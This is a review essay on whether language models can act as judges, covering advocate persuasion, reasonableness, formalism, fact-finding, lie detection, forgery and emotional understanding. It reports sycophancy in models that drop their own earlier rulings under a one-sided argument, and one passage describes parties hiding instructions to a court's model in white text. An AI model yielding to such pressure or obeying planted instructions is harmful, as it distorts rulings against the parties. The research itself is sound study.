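The first column comes from the trials in which the advocates saw only the facts and the legal question. The small model GPT-5-nano was easily swayed, although it looks like the most independent judge in that column. Swapping the order changed its result in 58% of trials, more often than coin tosses would have, and a single argument usually changed its answer. The three large commercial models at the top seldom changed their answers after a one-sided argument, which suggests that their answers don't depend only on the advocates. They still sided with the better advocate about seven times in ten.

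Swapping the order changes nothing of legal significance, so any effect is a defect. The swap changed between 11% and 58% of results across the 20 set-ups. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency, since a model can give different answers to the same question. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that level of consistency, two runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases even without a swap, so order may not have contributed to its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which would produce disagreement in about 3% to 6% of cases, so inconsistency alone is less likely to explain its 18%.

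In a variation of the one-sided test, Claude departed from its original answer 11% of the time when it received only the case and the opposing argument, and 55% of the time when the conversation also contained its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis link this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that training for helpfulness can produce. A hearing with two opposing parties largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. The problem could return if a court let the losing party argue against a draft ruling.

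Persuasion is sometimes legitimate, because a good advocate can improve a decision by raising a point the judge would otherwise have missed. To see whether this was happening, Suttle and Lillis matched advocates that had a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case against the same models without it. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, which would happen by luck only once in 256 times. The effect was small, though, and they found only weak signs that the summaries narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates. Legal substance accounts for part of the persuasion, and it is unclear how much of the rest is style.

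Nobody knows whether human judges would do better. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, says that finding out would require experiments on judges. He worries about access to justice, since a party who can pay for the best advocate, human or machine, gains an advantage before any persuadable judge. Human courts already have this problem. In the dispute over the disused e-mail address, the landlord might hire a lawyer while the tenant writes her own statement. A persuadable machine judge would preserve the landlord's advantage unless the court gave the tenant an equally good advocate. An AI advocate is a more realistic remedy than a second lawyer because it costs little, but it might invent citations.

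### What people find reasonable

Standards such as "reasonable wear" give a judge discretion, but they also refer to something beyond the judge's own opinion. A judge can apply them by asking what ordinary people would accept. Surveys could measure this but cost too much for most disputes, so judges usually rely on intuition. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) gives the example of a lawsuit over a television advertisement that appeared to offer a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

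Arbel tested whether language models could stand in for a survey by repeating three experiments that other researchers had run on people. A model might have memorised the legal textbook answer, and it might adjust its answers for consistency if it saw two versions of a case together. He therefore ran thousands of sessions, each with no memory of the others, and showed each a single, randomly chosen version, so that every session acted as a new participant.

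The models reproduced several patterns in people's judgments that textbooks would not predict. Like people in the original study, they judged carelessness more by whether others usually take a precaution than by the textbook test of whether it would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, as people did. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others.

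Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models, and asked each model every question 20 times. The questions asked directly for amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, how long a police traffic stop should last, and how long the delay before a criminal trial should be. About half the people named a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest named an ideal one.

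The models' answers differed statistically from people's but mostly fell within the human range, and they varied less. Sometimes a model gave nearly the same number every time, which turns a flexible standard into a fixed rule. If people think anything from 12 to 48 hours' notice is reasonable, a model that always answers 24 gives a sensible answer but hides the disagreement. The models also tended to favour governments and companies more than the human participants did, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic tests.

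Both studies were about ordinary people's views in general, but the judge in the deposit case has to decide about one carpet, after four years, with a stain of disputed size. Patel and colleagues deliberately left out such details and told the models not to explain their answers. Their results show that models can estimate roughly where most people draw the line, which would be useful to a judge, but not whether a model would adjust its answer sensibly when told that the tenant had a dog and the landlord had agreed to it.

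### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

At least one judge has asked language models what words ordinarily mean. In *Snell*, an American appeal decided in 2024, one issue was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked models about the word's ordinary meaning and described the exercise in a separate opinion. Norton and Rapoport point out that the answer did not affect the outcome. Newsom first thought the idea "positively ludicrous" but ended at "a pretty firm 'maybe'". In a second case, *Deleon*, he compared several models' answers about the phrase "physically restrained".

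A dictionary lists possible meanings of "landscaping" but doesn't settle whether a trampoline counts. A model is an attractive alternative because it has learned from an immense amount of ordinary writing and costs almost nothing to query. Arbel hopes that models could become a kind of dictionary for reasonableness, which judges could depart from as long as they did so openly.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, think such experiments have two gaps to close before courts can rely on them. The first is reliability. Small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question can reverse the answer, and a judge who put one question to one chatbot would not find out. They compare this approach to a survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Harvard Law School reports that experiments by a doctoral student named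 Chen also suggested that models are less stable "ordinary readers" than many people assume.

The second gap is that the method may not measure the right thing. Grimmelman and colleagues imagine a careful, enormous survey that asks people eating breakfast cereal how hot the sun is. Its results would be repeatable but would not reliably measure the sun's temperature. In the same way, a model might classify a trampoline as landscaping every time without reflecting how English speakers use the word "landscaping".

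Researchers can narrow both gaps. Arbel ran thousands of separate sessions and Patel and colleagues repeated their questions, which addresses reliability better than a single query does, and both teams compared the models' answers with those of real people. These comparisons support using models for rough estimates of common opinion, but not yet for disputed cases at the edge of a word's meaning, where people disagree and the models' narrower range of answers would mislead a judge most.

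Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that better measurement would not help. Somebody still has to choose the model, the question and how to read the answer, which undermines supporters' hope that a model will reduce the judge's own choices. Pruss and Allen also argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and that nobody has authorized the people who wrote the training text to decide what the law means. This objection would be stronger if the models matched public opinion perfectly, because judges might then treat an accurate opinion poll as law.

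Their argument is strongest for words in statutes and constitutions. It is weaker for insurance policies, because customers are entitled to rely on what the words commonly mean, so evidence of common usage is plainly relevant. But the judge still has to decide whose usage matters, since homeowners, gardeners and insurers may use "landscaping" differently.

### Is formalism a defect?

Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness in the war-crimes experiment was really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They argue that GPT-4o performed worse than the judges, since it decided as the students did and few people believe that students are better at judging. Posner asked the audience at his April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School.

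The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because students are unfit to judge for many reasons, such as never having run a trial, and their respect for precedent may not be one of them. The judges in that experiment also may not have been avoiding a bad result. They treated two defendants differently because of traits that had nothing to do with the legal question, then left those traits out of their written reasons, so a losing party could not challenge them on appeal.

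Posner's lecture explains this gap between what judges write and what moves them, and calls the written version the "official story" of law. He thinks AI systems learn the official story from judicial opinions and apply it literally, while human judges know from experience that it is incomplete. He also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But the judges in the war-crimes experiment had the same fault, so this objection counts against machines only if something else constrains human judges. Posner suggests a possible constraint when he describes judges as part of a complex institution, subject to higher courts and to political and social pressures.

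A judge can also soften the effect of a rule without breaking it. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), by Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, discusses the experiment. Norton says that when the law compels a bad result, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". But she may announce her ruling in court instead of writing an opinion, add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers early that they may get a ruling they will regret, and suggests they settle. Bankruptcy law also gives her limited power to do what is fair.

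An experiment that records only who won would capture none of this. Norton would look like a formalist in many cases by that measure, although she uses a great deal of discretion. The war-crimes experiment could therefore overstate how much a model that follows the rules resembles her, and it doesn't test whether the model would warn the parties when it should.

Whether formalism is a defect seems to depend on what the law requires. The 30-day deadline exists so that landlords and tenants can rely on it, and a judge who bends it for sympathetic people undermines that purpose. In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 always chose the legally correct state's law, which shows the advantage of a machine that applies rules strictly. But "reasonable wear" requires the judge to weigh circumstances, as do many rules with exceptions for hardship. A model that ignored fairness there would be misapplying the law,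 however strict it looked. Katz and Zamir's finding is therefore more troubling than the war-crimes result, since the law often requires balancing.

Formalists and realists have disagreed for a century about how often the law leaves room for judgment. Posner and Saran say in their paper's introduction that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions legal scholars have long failed to resolve. Posner prefers to have a person decide close cases, telling his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

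### Could training supply discretion?

If Posner is right about the official story, more training on judicial opinions would make a model more formalist. Opinions leave out the sympathies that affected the decision, and judges choose which facts to include after they have decided. A model could read every published opinion and still learn little about why a judge looked for an exception in one case but not another.

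Language models are trained on much more than judicial opinions, though, including dissents, memoirs, novels, newspaper reports about unfair rulings, and a century of realist scholarship on how judges decide cases. Arbel's results show that models absorbed popular ideas about carelessness and contracts that contradict the textbooks. Katz and Zamir's models also became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict judges' decisions instead of making their own. Models seem to have at least some of the missing knowledge already, but they don't use it when asked to act as judges.

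Newer systems may be better at using this room for judgment. On *JusticeAxis*, the test that places judgments between rigidity and ungrounded discretion, Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest to the lawyers' sound reference judgment in 91% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%. Among the smaller open models, the figures were 55% for Qwen3.8-27B and 34% for Gemma 4 31B. The leading models did much better than the earlier experiments would suggest, but the tests are very different, so the improvement can't be attributed to newer models alone. A model can also produce a judgment that resembles a sound one without weighing the case soundly.

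When Claude Sonnet 5 failed to reach the sound judgment, it was three times as likely to be too rigid as too free. The smaller open models were more often too free, so rigidity is not a fixed trait of language models. Adding a legal search system to Qwen3.8-27B raised its share of sound judgments from 55% to 80% and almost eliminated discretion without a legal basis. It did not reduce the share of rigid judgments, which rose slightly from 15% to 18%.

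Developers could try to correct this with further training, but they would first have to decide which decisions to reward. Training on judges' actual rulings would teach a model to be swayed by whatever swayed those judges, including a defendant's likeability and arbitrary anchors. Lawyers could instead write examples of sound discretion, as they did for *JusticeAxis*, and a model could learn from thousands of them. That looks feasible for common types of case, where lawyers largely agree on what sound discretion is. In hard cases they disagree, so the developer's choice of lawyers would influence which side tends to win. Patel and colleagues found that models already lean towards companies and the government, which suggests that developers may make such choices without intending to.

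## Can current systems establish the facts of a dispute?

Most of the legal tests described so far gave the model the facts, and it only had to decide what followed from them. This was true of the car accident, the war-crimes appeal and the cases that Suttle and Lillis gave to rival advocates. Such tests are easier to build because published judgments already set out the facts. But *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that courts usually settle the facts only when they reach judgment, so a program that starts from those facts has information that nobody has at the beginning of a real case. In the deposit dispute, for example, the parties disagree about whether the carpet had a dark stain on the day the tenant left.

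### What a trial judge does

Both sides in that dispute have brought photographs, but the judge has to notice that neither has said who had keys to the flat after the tenant moved out. She can ask who had them, and can order the landlord to produce the original image file. She then asks the tenant when she took her pictures, and compares the two accounts with each other and with the photographs.

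The judge may still be unsure at the end, in which case the burden of proof determines who loses. Suppose the landlord bears it and must show that the tenant more likely than not left the stain. If the judge thinks the chances are exactly even, the landlord loses. Finally, she states her findings and explains why she believed one account over the other, so that the losing party has something to challenge.

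### Two pieces of evidence

Judges rarely put numbers on evidence, but probability theory shows how the weighing ought to work. All the figures in this example are invented.

Before looking at any evidence, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the stain was there when the tenant left. This prior equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then looks at the landlord's photograph. She thinks there is a 90% chance he would have such a photograph if the stain was there, and a 30% chance if it wasn't, perhaps because a workman spilled something the next day. Dividing 90% by 30% gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which measures how strongly the photograph supports the landlord. The second piece of evidence is a cleaner's written statement that she saw a dark stain the morning after the tenant left. The judge thinks this statement is 80% likely if the stain was there and 40% likely if it wasn't, so its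 likelihood ratio is 2.

If the two pieces are independent, she multiplies:

0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 equal a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. That is above the civil threshold of 50%, so the landlord has proved the stain.

Now suppose the judge asks the cleaner a few questions, and she admits that she doesn't remember the carpet and wrote her statement after the landlord had shown her his photograph. The correct formula allows for this:

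O(H | E₁, E₂) = O(H) × P(E₁ | H)/P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁)/P(E₂ | not H, E₁)

Here O means odds, H is the claim that the stain was there, E₁ is the photograph and E₂ is the statement. The last fraction measures how much the statement adds for someone who already has the photograph. The cleaner would have written the same statement whether or not the tenant had left the stain, so the fraction equals 1. The odds fall to 0.25 × 3 × 1 = 0.75, a probability of 43%, and the tenant wins. If the cleaner had some memory of her own, the fraction would lie between 1 and 2, and the landlord would need it to exceed 4/3 to win.

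A fact-finder would miss this if it only counted the items on each side, or if it read the file carefully but could not ask the cleaner anything. The prior also matters. A judge who started at 50% would reach 86% if the evidence were independent and 75% if it were not, so the landlord would win either way. Human judges seldom state their prior. A machine would also need one, and its developers might not know what it was.

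### Trials with simulated parties

Some researchers have used language models to simulate whole trials. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, adapted 100 real Chinese civil cases. One model played the judge and another played both parties. Following the stages of a Chinese civil trial, the parties presented evidence and objected to each other's, the judge could ask further questions, both sides argued, and the judge gave judgment. Summaries written after the main stages carried the important points forward. A further model then compared each judgment with the real court's.

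For comparison, the same judge models wrote judgments directly from the case facts, without a trial. The trial raised their scores by 2% to 7%, depending on the model. The models improved most clearly at deciding who was liable for what, and remained weakest on sums of money.

However, the simulated judge normally received the facts that the real court had established, so we can learn little about fact-finding from most of the results. In the most relevant experiment, a smaller one on 30 cases, Chen and colleagues withheld those facts, so the judge had only the other case materials and the simulated hearing. Its score fell by about 10%. Just changing the order in which the parties presented their evidence lowered the score by about 7%, roughly as much as removing the judge's tool for looking up statutes, though order often affects people too.

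A fall of 10% may sound modest, but the score measures how closely the judgment matches the real one, and a judge can reach the right result from the wrong facts. Thirty cases are also few, and the paper reports only average scores. A model did the marking, which is a reason for caution after GPT-4o gave the failed Polish exam papers nearly full marks. (The marker here, Kimi K2.5, also played the judge in some of the trials. It didn't obviously favour itself, since it gave another model's judgments a higher average.)

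A deeper limitation of the simulation is that the model playing the tenant has only the file to draw on. If the judge asks when she took her photographs and the file doesn't say, the model must either decline to answer or make something up. A good question might help a real tenant remember, and a real cleaner can admit something that appears in no document. Simulations can therefore show whether a model organises evidence sensibly, but they are a poor test of whether it can uncover facts that aren't in the file.

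*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), an earlier simulation of criminal trials, also starts from a prepared file containing an indictment and the evidence. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulates jurors instead. They read the background and the evidence in a single opening stage, then heard an emotional speech from the defendant. They tended to keep their first impressions. The speech could hurt the defendant as well as help, and jurors' ideology and their affinity with the defendant influenced the result. Psychologists have found similar patterns in people, which makes the simulation useful to lawyers who want to rehearse a case, but these patterns are faults in a fact-finder. The speech replaced cross-examination, so nobody tested whether the jurors would change their minds after a lawyer exposed a contradiction.

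### How well people detect lies

Much of the case for human judges rests on the belief that they can tell when a witness is lying. Appeal courts often defer to a trial judge's view of a witness, partly because they did not see the witness themselves.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard evidence on lie detection, combined results from 206 papers in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Experience seems to add very little. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, people whose work should have given them practice, including police officers, judges and psychiatrists, averaged 54.5% in the same research, against 53.3% for novices.

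Such an impression is weak evidence. People judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47 divided by 39). If the judge in the deposit case puts the chance that the tenant is lying at 50%, and then gets the feeling that the tenant is lying, the judge should raise that estimate to about 55%. The landlord's photograph, with its ratio of 3, would have raised it to 75%.

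Demeanour seems to be a bad guide to whether someone is lying. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* concludes that several decades of work up to 2020 had found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying, and that the popular theory of fleeting "micro-expressions" has no scientific support.

The 54% does not measure how well judges find facts, though. In the typical experiment, according to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), students lie or tell the truth about their opinions or something they saw, and other people watch them on video. The viewers cannot ask questions or compare the story with documents, whereas a trial judge can do both. Nobody knows how accurately judges detect lies in real trials, because courts seldom learn afterwards who lied. So the research undermines the claim that judges read demeanour well, but they may still catch liars, probably when other evidence, such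 as a bank statement, contradicts the story. The research also strengthens the doubts about Paar's appeal to shared human experience, since that experience seems to make people only a few percentage points more accurate than chance.

### How well machines detect lies

Language models are about as bad as people at telling true statements from false ones when they have only the statement to judge. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 true and false statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The models were right 54.6% of the time. If truths and lies were equally common in the sample, the models recognised about 63% of the truths and 46% of the lies, which is close to the human pattern.

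Hoping that theory might help, Markowitz and Levine gave the models seven psychological theories of lying, one at a time. For half of the judgments, software also retrieved relevant passages from the research literature, but this made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory mainly changed how often the models judged statements true, from 32% under one theory to 88% under another, while accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. A court could therefore change its model's instructions and make it much more or less likely to accept testimony, without making it noticeably better at identifying truthful witnesses.

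Larger models may not solve the problem. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and a large Llama model were not notably more accurate than smaller ones and tended to judge statements truthful. It suggests that models trained to be helpful may judge a statement by its plausibility rather than by why someone might have written it. Those models are old by now, but of the four models that Markowitz and Levine tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, was both the most accurate and the most likely to judge statements truthful.

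Programs trained specifically to detect lies seem to do much better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 such classifiers and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4%. Large language models did slightly worse here than simple statistical methods, mostly because researchers had only prompted them, not trained them for the task. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the estimate leaves out newer models. Methods in which trained people score a transcript for particular features reach about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75% for any method that relies on a person's words.

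The 74% figure probably overstates how accurate these programs would be in court. About four in ten of the studies concerned fake reviews, and only one in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Accuracy dropped by almost five percentage points on average when researchers tested a classifier on a different set of data, and in some studies it dropped to chance when the subject changed. For statements collected in face-to-face experiments, which are closer to testimony, estimated accuracy is only 62%, with a wide margin of error.

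Markowitz and Levine mention an earlier study in which language models reached nearly 80% on statements from real trials. But Loconte and colleagues note that labels for trial testimony typically come from the court's decision. A model that scores well on such data may have learned which witnesses courts believe, and it would repeat the courts' mistakes.

A detector that really was 74% accurate would still flag many honest people as liars. Suppose 100 witnesses testify and ten of them lie. If the detector is equally accurate on lies and truths, it flags about seven of the liars and about 23 of the 90 honest witnesses. Roughly three out of four of the people it flags would be honest.

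Keeping a person in charge doesn't clearly help. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate detector perform worse, and others in which people relied on the software too much. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the error its title describes. Judges might therefore ignore a detector's correct results and follow its mistakes.

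### What requires being there

If demeanour carries so little information, being in the room matters mainly because it lets the judge ask questions, and how she asks them can make a difference. Loconte and colleagues cite research on interviews that make lying take more effort, for example by having a witness tell her story backwards. Accuracy in telling truth from lies was 71% with such interviews and 56% with ordinary ones.

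Asking questions doesn't require a human body. Software can already transcribe speech, speak aloud, follow live video and ask follow-up questions. It could check the tenant's answers against her whole file as she talks and immediately detect that the second date she gives contradicts an e-mail. It is less certain that a model would choose good questions. Researchers could test this by removing an important fact from a real file, such as who had the keys, giving that fact to a human actor, and seeing whether the model asks about it. This would be closer to the judge's task than a simulation in which every participant has read the same papers.

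In *Artificial intelligence and litigation*, which uses figures from 2021, the Australian barrister Farrands described a more basic obstacle. He argued that judges combine a closed set of data (the admitted evidence) with an open one (their experience of life), whereas a computer has only a closed set. The distinction is useful, but language models have blurred it. The worked example required an estimate of how often a stain appears in an empty flat after a tenant has left. This takes general knowledge about workmen, viewings and landlords, and a model trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing has much of it. The model lacks knowledge of the particular building and landlord, as would a judge new to the town.

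Some facts can only be checked in person. In a dispute over a tenant's deposit, somebody may have to lift the carpet to see whether a stain has soaked through, try to clean it, and ask the neighbour who came and went. A landlord's video shows only what he chooses to film. Human judges rarely make these checks themselves, and instead rely on the parties to bring evidence or appoint an expert. A machine judge could send the same expert with the same instructions if its orders had legal force. It would need to assess whether an inspection was worth the cost, which is doubtful for a small deposit, and detect when the expert had inspected the wrong patch of carpet.

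Remote questioning might supply nearly everything a human judge gets in court if the dispute depends on documents. It would supply much less if the key witness has not come forward or will not talk to a machine.

### Evidence that somebody made up

Image generators can now produce a convincing photograph of a stained carpet in seconds, and language models can write a cleaner's statement and an invoice for the repair. A judge may believe such forgeries, and the ease of making them also harms people whose evidence is genuine.

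In the worked example, the judge saw a 30% chance that the landlord would have his photograph even if the tenant had not left the stain. If anyone can fake such a picture, she might raise that to 60%. The photograph's likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and even with an independent cleaner the odds come to 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75. The landlord's chance drops from 60% to 43%, so he loses even if his photograph of the stain is genuine. The tenant can exploit the same doubt by calling every picture a fake. The photograph is weaker evidence for human and machine fact-finders alike.

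Forgery also makes it harder to judge whether pieces of evidence are independent. If the landlord generated a photograph, an invoice and an e-mail from a contractor, they would look like three sources, but they would be no stronger evidence than his word, and their agreement should not count as corroboration.

Using a machine to establish facts carries some risks that using a human judge doesn't. A party could hide an instruction to the model in a document, for instance in white text on a white page. The court's software could strip out hidden text, but its developers would have to anticipate each new trick. It may be harder to stop parties from rehearsing. If the court used a model that anyone can buy, the landlord could try a hundred versions of his statement on it at home and submit the one it rated most believable.

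Forgery-detection software can help, but its result is just more evidence with its own likelihood ratio, and a forger can test his work against the same software before submitting it. Methods of judging testimony by its wording have a similar weakness. According to one theory that Markowitz and Levine tested, honest people include details that somebody could check, while liars avoid them. Applying this theory doesn't involve checking the details, so a liar can use a language model to add as many as he likes.

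Both human and AI fact-finders can rely more on evidence that the parties don't control. The judge could ask for the inventory that both parties signed when the tenancy began, or for the photo file on the landlord's phone, along with the pictures he took just before and after it. If his statement says that he hired a carpet cleaner on day 12, someone can call the firm to check.

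## Can current systems understand human emotion?

Someone can check the landlord's story by calling a carpet-cleaning firm, but no similar call would reveal what the tenant felt when she cried at the hearing. Her feelings may still matter to the case in several ways.

### What emotion does in a case

Emotion is sometimes evidence. The tenant's fear could explain her confused dates, and in a criminal trial the victim's fear may help the court decide whether a demand for money was a robbery. Cognitive empathy is enough to use such evidence, and affective empathy adds little.

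Many courts also give a lighter sentence to an offender who shows remorse, so the judge has to distinguish regret for the crime from regret at being caught, which again takes cognitive empathy. Deciding how much to shorten the sentence requires understanding what punishment does to a person, and it is less clear that someone who had never shared another's suffering could understand that.

Finally, people want a judge to hear them, even if they lose. The tenant can't see the judge's feelings, so she has to rely on the judge's questions, tone and reasons to tell whether she was heard. A system with cognitive empathy might produce all three. But if she wants the judge to actually care, a convincing imitation of care wouldn't give her that.

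*The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* (2011), by the law professor Terry Maroney, describes the standard view in Western legal culture that a good judge has no emotions about a case, or puts them aside if she does. According to Vanderbilt University's *An angry judge can be a good judge* (2013), Sonia Sotomayor expressed this view at her 2009 confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, in response to the charge that she was too "empathetic". By this standard, a machine without feelings would start with an advantage.

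Maroney thinks judges should regulate their emotions instead of trying to eliminate them. An angry judge might examine her anger, accept it or change it. Maroney argues that emotion doesn't always make people careless or biased, and she calls anger "the quintessentially judicial emotion" because it involves recognising a wrong, blaming someone for it and assigning a punishment. Maroney (2020), in *Judicial Emotion as Vice or Virtue, Perspectives both Ancient and New*, draws on Aristotle, who thought that a good person gets angry with the right people and to the right degree. If she is right, a machine that feels nothing lacks something that good judges use, and it would need a substitute.

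### Tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists use tests with right and wrong answers to measure cognitive empathy and other skills. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

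| Test | What the test-taker has to choose | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion that a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions that a character feels in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Helpful thoughts about one's own setback at work | 86% | 56% |
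| GECo Management | A response to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

In one STEU question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The natural answer is relief, because something unpleasant has ended. A question from the last test is closer to a judge's work. A colleague cries as he tells you he has lost his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options include listening until he calms down and risking being late, cancelling the meeting and comforting him over coffee, and putting him off until another day.

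The comparison flatters the models a little. The human groups had between 112 and 200 members, mostly students, university staff and paid online workers, so 56% is not an average for the whole population. Full lists of the questions for three of the tests are also available online, and the models may have seen them in training. Schlegel and colleagues have a partial answer to this. They asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions, with answers, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who scored 62% on the old ones and 63% on the new. A program that had only memorised the originals could hardly have done that. (The match holds only on average. People scored 93% on the new version of the STEM and 69% on the old one.)

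The larger limitation is that a high score shows only knowledge of how emotions usually work, because experts or theories of emotion determine the right answers. A real Alfonso might be terrified because he owed his job to that supervisor. A judge could ask him how he feels, but a test-taker can't and doesn't need to, because the story contains everything relevant and nobody in it is hiding anything. Many people in court have reasons to hide or exaggerate what they feel.

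### Hidden feelings, long conversations and other cultures

Models are much worse at identifying emotions that people don't show openly. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 questions in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified apparent emotions 60% of the time but hidden ones only 32%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on hidden emotions, with 38%. The models did better in Chinese, where GPT-5 reached 58%.

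In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the emotion as grievance, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues found that models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for hurt. In court, the same mistake could lead a model to interpret a witness's defiance as hurt. Still, a reasonable person might also call the junior colleague aggrieved, so some of these errors may reflect debatable labels.

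Researchers can avoid debatable emotion labels by asking people to label their own emotions. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven Americans held 200 real conversations with language models and recorded their emotions as they went, using a standard list of 20 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then read each conversation turn by turn and tried to name those emotions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ten models scored between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other scored lower. Partial credit for near misses, such as "nervous" for "jittery", raised the best score only to 0.28.

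These scores are far below 81%, although both studies are about recognising emotion. Choosing one of five words for a character in a story is much easier than guessing which of 20 words a real person picked and when they picked it. People might also do badly at the second task. In a small pilot, three people tried to predict which replies the participants had preferred in seven of the conversations. One did no better than chance, while another beat the best model's average.

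With partial credit, the models scored 0.31 for participants without a mental-health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one. All eleven models showed this gap, though only five participants had a diagnosis. If the gap holds up in larger samples, it is a serious problem for courts, since many people go to court at a very difficult time in their lives. Telling the models about a participant's mood and psychological profile in advance mostly didn't improve their overall results.

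As conversations went on, the models became slightly worse at describing how the other model had behaved, with accuracy falling from 87% to 83%, but they read the participant's emotions about as well as before. However, the conversations, with a minimum of five exchanges, were short compared with a court hearing, which can last all day.

Culture is another difficulty. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected situations that people from different cultures react to differently. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asians, who associate them with funerals, but may look peaceful or even festive to others. Native speakers of seven languages chose which of 14 emotions was correct for their own culture. The best of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them on 47% of the written situations and 41% of those with a picture.

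Dai and colleagues selected situations on which cultures disagree, so these figures don't measure how models would do in ordinary court cases. Putting the question in a person's own language doesn't solve the problem. One model, Gemma 3 27B, was right about Japanese reactions to the illustrated situations 30% of the time when prompted in Japanese and 44% of the time when prompted in English. *ArtECulture* (2026), which tests models on emotional responses to images, also found a Western bias that the language of the prompt couldn't fully explain. Training on examples from the cultures concerned brought large gains, so developers can probably reduce this weakness if they collect the examples.

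### Replies that sound compassionate

Recognising a feeling and responding well to it are separate skills. Lv and colleagues also had judges compare the models' replies in emotional conversations. GPT-5 was among the best at recognising emotions, but its replies ranked last of nine in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model which was worse at recognising emotions, ranked first in English.

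In one of the Chinese conversations, a woman had made a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then listed possible solutions. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but had forgotten the day that mattered most to her, though she had not said that this was what hurt.

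Several studies have found that people rate AI replies as more compassionate than human ones. Schlegel and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT's answers to medical questions in an online forum scored higher for empathy than physicians' answers. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht found that readers preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from an AI.

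Those readers were looking at replies to somebody else. The source seems to matter more to the person who has the problem. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reported that AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies and told some of them that a human had written the replies. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling and care.

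That last detail suggests that people want affective empathy from whoever is comforting them and discount it when they think it comes from a machine. A court could hardly hide that its judge was a machine, so the lower ratings are the ones that apply to the tenant. Whether she would also think the procedure less fair is a separate question.

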